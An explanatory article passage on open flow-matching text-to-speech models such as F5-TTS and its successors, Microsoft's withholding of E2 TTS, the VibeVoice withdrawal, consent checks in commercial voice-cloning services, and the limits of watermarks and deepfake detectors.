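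*F5R-TTS* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, kept the F5-TTS network almost unchanged and added reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own output. The model generated groups of clips, and a speech recogniser and a speaker-recognition model scored them. Training then favoured clips that scored above their group's average. This method requires the probability of each output, but F5-TTS produces a single direction at each step, so the team changed the last layer to produce an average direction and a spread around it.

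They trained the system on 7,226 hours of Mandarin and used 100 of those hours for reinforcement learning. WER fell from 2.10% to 1.48%, and similarity rose from 0.698 to 0.730. The training rewarded both word accuracy and similarity, but the tests used different scoring models, so the system is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of its training scorers. On tongue twisters and repetitive sentences, WER fell only from 11.3% to 10.6%, so rewarding correct words evidently did little to fix the alignment failures that hard sentences expose.

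In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba applied a similar method directly to the released F5-TTS weights. They report better intelligibility and similarity, and listeners preferred the results.

### Cloning without a transcript

Like E2 TTS, F5-TTS needs a transcript of the audio prompt, and several successors try to remove this requirement. Liu and colleagues found that leaving the transcript out causes errors because the new text moves into the transcript's positions. Their *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* fills the gap with placeholder symbols and a full stop. On English recordings from volunteers, WER was 7.1% without these additions and 1.6% with them.

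Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of real speech worked almost as well as using all 95,000. On audiobooks, the adapted model had a SIM-o of 0.687, compared with 0.668 for F5-TTS, but listeners rated F5-TTS slightly higher for both likeness and naturalness. Liu and colleagues blame the artificial prompts used in training, which have a flatter intonation than real speech.

A transcript can also make the output worse when speech is hard to recognise. In *Transcript-Free Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech via Speech Feature Conditioning*, Eom, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested F5-TTS on speakers with dysarthria, which weakens control of the muscles used in speech. They replaced the transcript with features that another speech model extracts from the recording, and WER fell from 24.6% to 10.4%. The new version also did better than F5-TTS with a perfect transcript, so recognition errors were only part of the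 problem.

*X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the transcript-free approach to 30 languages. The team started from the version 1 weights of F5-TTS and continued training on 420,000 hours of speech. They replaced ordinary spelling with phonetic symbols for every language except Chinese, which brings back the pronunciation step that E2 TTS had removed. Because the symbols are shared across languages, the model can apply what it learns about a sound in one language to another.

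### F5-TTS among newer systems

Xu and colleagues also compared F5-TTS with larger systems from 2026. The figures for F5-TTS, MOSS-TTS and OmniVoice come from their own papers. Real-time factors are for an RTX 4090 graphics card.

| System | Parameters | Real-time factor | English WER | English SIM-o | Mandarin WER | Mandarin SIM-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 0.3 billion | 0.065 | 1.89% | 0.66 | 1.74% | 0.75 |
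| X-Voice, no transcript | 0.4 billion | 0.073 | 1.30% | 0.65 | 1.28% | 0.76 |
| OmniVoice | 0.8 billion | 0.198 | 1.60% | 0.74 | 0.84% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.7 billion | 1.754 | 1.08% | 0.71 | 0.92% | 0.77 |
| Fish Audio S2 | 4 billion | 4.801 | 1.37% | 0.65 | 1.14% | 0.73 |
| MOSS-TTS | 8 billion | 0.643 | 1.92% | 0.69 | 1.46% | 0.76 |

F5-TTS is no longer among the most accurate systems, but it was the fastest in this comparison, about 27 times as fast as Qwen3-TTS. Its accuracy scores come from the quick setting with 16 evaluations. With 32, its Mandarin WER is 1.56%. The differences in English are less meaningful because every system has a lower WER than the real recordings, at 2.06%. OmniVoice has the strongest claim to have overtaken F5-TTS because it makes fewer errors and matches voices more closely in both languages, though it runs at about a third of the speed.

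### Microsoft researchers test the outsiders' model

By October 2026, researchers at Microsoft were using the open reproduction of E2 TTS. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (Zadorozhnyy, Goksen and colleagues, 2026) tests a correction to how such models generate speech, using downloaded weights that Chen and colleagues had trained.

The correction applies to the part of the grid that holds the audio prompt. This part also starts as noise and moves towards speech, although the system discards it at the end. Training only penalises errors in the hidden part of a recording, so the network's directions for the prompt can be wrong. These errors build up from step to step and affect the new speech, because the network processes both parts together. But the system can easily calculate the correct values for the prompt by mixing the recording with the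 original noise, as in training.

Zadorozhnyy and colleagues restore these values before every evaluation, without retraining or extra passes through the network. On English audiobooks, WER fell from 2.72% to 2.44% for the open E2 TTS and from 1.89% to 1.61% for F5-TTS. Similarity rose slightly for both. On the English volunteers' recordings, the correction left the WER of E2 TTS unchanged at 2.32%.

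Chen and colleagues' results table lists the open E2 TTS as trained on Libriheavy, the audiobook collection Microsoft used for the original. But they trained it on Emilia, so the scores are for their reimplementation, not Microsoft's unreleased model.

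## Microsoft's decision not to release the model

In an ethics statement at the foot of the E2 TTS project page, Microsoft calls the system "purely a research project" and says it currently has no plans to build it into a product or "expand access to the public". It lists possible uses, including education, accessibility and translation, and two risks, "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". Spoofing means fooling software that recognises people by their voices, such as a bank's telephone login, and impersonation means fooling human listeners.

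Microsoft never says that it withheld the model because of these risks. It is reasonable to guess that it did, but Microsoft may also have had no plans for a product because the model was a prototype that no product team had asked for.

The statement says that real-world use with new speakers should include a protocol to ensure that the speaker approves and a model that detects synthetic speech. Since E2 TTS exists to copy new speakers' voices, these conditions would cover almost any release. For its own experiments, Microsoft assumed "that the user agrees to be the target speaker". The voices in the main tests came from a public audiobook collection, so Microsoft was assuming the speakers' consent rather than documenting it.

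The September 2024 version of the paper has no ethics statement. Someone who reads only the paper gets the method without the warning.

### What Microsoft published and what it kept

The table sets what Eskimez and colleagues published or kept beside what Chen and colleagues used for their reproduction.

| Part of E2 TTS | Published by Microsoft? | What Chen and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| Method and network design | Yes | The same design, with small changes |
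| Training settings | Yes | Largely the same settings |
| 50,000 hours of audiobooks | Already public | Emilia, about 95,000 hours |
| 200,000 hours of Microsoft's transcribed speech | No | Emilia |
| 200,000 hours of untranscribed speech for pre-training | No | No pre-training |
| Code | No | Their own, which they released |
| Trained weights | No | Their own, which they released |
| List of test clips | Yes | Their own list, which they released |

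Both teams trained with the same update size, the same peak learning rate of 0.000075 and the same warm-up of 20,000 updates, during which the learning rate rises gradually. Finding such values by trial and error is expensive when each attempt takes days on data-centre chips. Most of what Microsoft withheld came from computing time and data collection, which a well-equipped laboratory could supply for itself.

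### The same statement for VALL-E 2

Microsoft announced another voice-cloning system, VALL-E 2, in the same month. Unlike E2 TTS, it generates speech in sequence, as the original VALL-E does. The ethics statement on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page is nevertheless identical to the one for E2 TTS, apart from the model's name. Microsoft evidently used a standard text, so the statement is weak evidence of any particular judgement about E2 TTS.

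The press paid more attention to VALL-E 2 and took the statement as a judgment of how powerful the model was. Live Science called it "too dangerous to release" in the headline of *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* and gave the risk of misuse as Microsoft's reason. The Decoder used the subheading "No release due to high risk of misuse" in *VALL-E 2*. Microsoft had mentioned only "potential risks" and had not given them as its reason for withholding the model.

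PC Gamer's article *Microsoft's latest speech generator is so good it's afraid to release it* asked whether the concern was genuine or "a clever marketing ruse". It offered no evidence of a ruse, and a stock paragraph at the bottom of a research page would attract little attention. Its other objections are harder to dismiss. Anyone could have foreseen the misuse before the work began, and PC Gamer found it hard to imagine that this model "or something very similar" would not get out eventually. A model very similar to E2 TTS was available by October.

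### VibeVoice, released and then withdrawn

A year later, Microsoft did release a text-to-speech model. VibeVoice, released on 25 August 2025, can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September, Microsoft withdrew the speech-generation code. It wrote in the project's log, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't describe those uses, so the log doesn't show how serious the misuse was or whether it involved cloned voices.

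In an earlier version of the log, preserved in ivanrdg's copy of the project, *VibeVoice*, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository until it was confident "that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer can guarantee that for software that runs on other people's computers. In the current version, Microsoft states only that it removed the code.

By then other people had copies. According to its notice, brenth82's GitHub copy, *VibeVoice*, exists to preserve the code after the official removal. It also adds unofficial tools for further training. The Hugging Face page for *VibeVoice* is labeled a duplicate of another user's re-upload of the model and includes a thank-you to that user.

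Microsoft's own withdrawal was also partial. Its documentation, mirrored as *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the larger model's weights as disabled but links to the smaller model's weights, which have their own Microsoft page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*.

In December 2025 Microsoft released a faster model, VibeVoice-Realtime, but supplied its voices only as embeddings, which are recordings already converted into numbers that the network can use. Users can choose among these voices but have to contact the team for a custom one. According to the notice preserved in ivanrdg's copy, the embedded format reduces the risk of deepfakes and makes speech start sooner.

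Releasing a speech model without its voice encoder is a compromise that the E2 TTS statement doesn't consider. It gives the public a working model without a ready means of copying any voice. This approach is less suited to E2 TTS, which has no separate voice encoder to leave out. Its network takes the frames of the audio prompt directly, so anyone with the weights could supply a new recording to copy.

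### The voice cloning Microsoft sells

Microsoft was already selling voice cloning when it described E2 TTS, so its decision not to release the model was not a refusal to offer cloning at all. Li (2025) reports in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* that the company made its personal voice service generally available on 21 May 2024, about five weeks before Eskimez and colleagues submitted their paper. Keeping E2 TTS private also avoided creating a free competitor to that paid service, although Microsoft has not named this as a motive.

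The 2025 upgrade that Li describes needs 5 to 90 seconds of speech and covers more than 100 languages and regional varieties. Li says only that its architecture is a Transformer, which is also true of E2 TTS and many other systems, so the description doesn't establish that the product uses any part of E2 TTS.

Access works in stages:

1. A business applies for access. Microsoft restricts the programming interface to eligible customers and approved uses.
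2. The speaker records a set sentence, giving their own name and the company's and acknowledging that the company will create and use "a synthetic version of my voice".
3. Microsoft uses the recording to verify that the person who consented is also the person in the voice sample.
4. The service creates a voice profile, from which the business can generate speech.

The terms also require customers to disclose that the speech is synthetic, and forbid impersonation. Every clip carries a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. Li reports that Microsoft's detector recognised watermarks with an average accuracy above 99.7%, even after various kinds of audio editing.

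These rules closely match the conditions in the E2 TTS statement. The recorded sentence is a protocol for the speaker's approval. The watermark only partly meets the second condition, because its detector can identify speech from Microsoft's service but not from anyone else's model.

Microsoft applies the same consent procedure to a newer model, MAI-Voice-2, which it launched in June 2026. According to the *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), the model clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, and customers must apply for access and upload the speaker's recorded consent. In *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026), Microsoft says, "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible." That can only be true of its own service, and only if customers cannot pass off a synthetic consent recording as real.

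By Microsoft's account, the products are at least as realistic as E2 TTS. In its tests of MAI-Voice-2 across 11 languages, listeners preferred the generated speech in 45.5% of 2,222 responses and real recordings in 44%. For E2 TTS, the figures were 33% each. According to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2.1* page, the current version needs only five seconds of audio and costs $22 per million characters of text. Microsoft evidently considers human-like cloning safe enough to sell, provided that it controls who can use it and can cut them off.

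### What machines can and cannot catch

The E2 TTS results include some evidence about the spoofing risk. The SIM-o scores come from the kind of software that voice identification relies on, and the best clones scored, on average, at least as close to the prompt as a second genuine recording of the same speaker.

A bank's system would be a harder test. The researchers compared each clone with the recording it imitated, whereas a bank would compare it with a different recording of the customer, and may also screen for synthetic audio before checking identity. The averages therefore don't measure how often a clone would fool a bank, but they show why a similar voice is poor proof of identity on its own.

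Detection software offers some protection, but the 95% accuracy in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* is less reassuring for a service that handles many calls. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake and the software misclassifies 5% of both real and fake calls. Out of 1,000 calls, it would probably catch the fake one but would also flag about 50 real ones. A bank could use the software to prompt a second check, but it couldn't reasonably hang up on every flagged caller.

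Chen and colleagues also warned of spoofing when they published F5-TTS, and called it "imperative to implement watermarks and develop a detection model". Their ethics statement describes no watermark or detector of their own. Like Microsoft, they describe their work as "purely a research project", but they released all their code and trained models.

A watermark would be less effective for F5-TTS than for Azure. Microsoft adds the signal on its own servers, where customers can't interfere, but someone who runs an open model at home can usually edit the program to skip the watermark. Identifying speech from open models therefore depends more on detectors that can recognise unmarked speech.

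### Arguments for and against withholding

One argument for withholding the model is that it delays misuse. Chen and colleagues, the F5-TTS team, released their weights about 15 weeks after Microsoft submitted its paper. Without Microsoft's weights, would-be impersonators had to wait at least that long for a trained model of this design from that team. But a delay protects people only if someone uses it, for instance to replace voice logins with something safer. Impersonators could also already buy voice cloning from companies such as ElevenLabs, though The Decoder noted that ElevenLabs needed longer samples.

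Withholding the model also made impersonation harder, because very few would-be impersonators can afford to train one themselves. That obstacle disappeared once one team trained a reproduction and posted it for anyone to download. The open reproduction makes more word errors, but these would hardly deter an impersonator, who cares most about likeness.

A third argument is that a large company can help establish a norm that cloning requires consent by holding back a model and asking for the speaker's approval. Microsoft's own products follow that norm. A norm binds only those who accept it, though, and people who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do. Chen and colleagues named the same risk as Microsoft but released their models to support open research.

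The main argument against Microsoft's approach is that withholding the weights achieves little if publishing the method leads to public weights within months. In Microsoft's defense, the method has scientific value, and the finding that a speech model can learn alignment by itself was useful to researchers with no interest in cloning voices. The published method was also less complete than it appeared. Chen and colleagues struggled with Mandarin and redesigned the network, so Microsoft's weights would have saved them considerable work.

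Microsoft could have kept the method secret too. Eskimez and colleagues mention ByteDance's Seed-TTS, a system from the same period that seemed to share many features with theirs. Its developers had not explained it in detail. Secrecy makes copying harder, but it also prevents outsiders from learning why a system works. Since two companies had apparently reached similar designs at about the same time, a third group might have done so without Microsoft's paper.

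Withholding the model also hinders defenders. People who build detectors need examples of fake speech, and outsiders can't produce any with Microsoft's model or test how easily it fools voice identification. This mattered most in the first months. Defenders can now use the open reproduction and F5-TTS, which are also the versions an impersonator could obtain. They are inexact substitutes, because a different vocoder changes the sound that a detector analyses. Microsoft could have reduced this problem by lending the model to selected security researchers without releasing it publicly.

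### Consent checks beside free downloads

Other companies have adopted consent checks like Microsoft's. Google released a cloning model, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, on 23 September 2026. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users must supply a 30-second sample and a spoken statement of consent, and that the system checks that both come from the same person. Google watermarks the output and attaches a digital record of origin to cloned speech.

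On the same day, the speech company Speechify stopped accepting unverified declarations of consent from customers. Its old system asked for a full name and an email address, which anyone could enter. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker now has to complete a challenge before the service will create the voice.

Downloadable models work without such checks. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) describes making a narrator for a children's game with Qwen3-TTS, an open model that runs on a personal computer. For a demonstration, he cloned his own voice from 28 seconds of a conference talk. The cloning command takes an audio file and requires no proof of consent. Ronacher writes that even an imperfect recording gives a "halfway convincing version of a person", and that it wouldn't be hard to trick someone's grandmother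 over a bad phone line.
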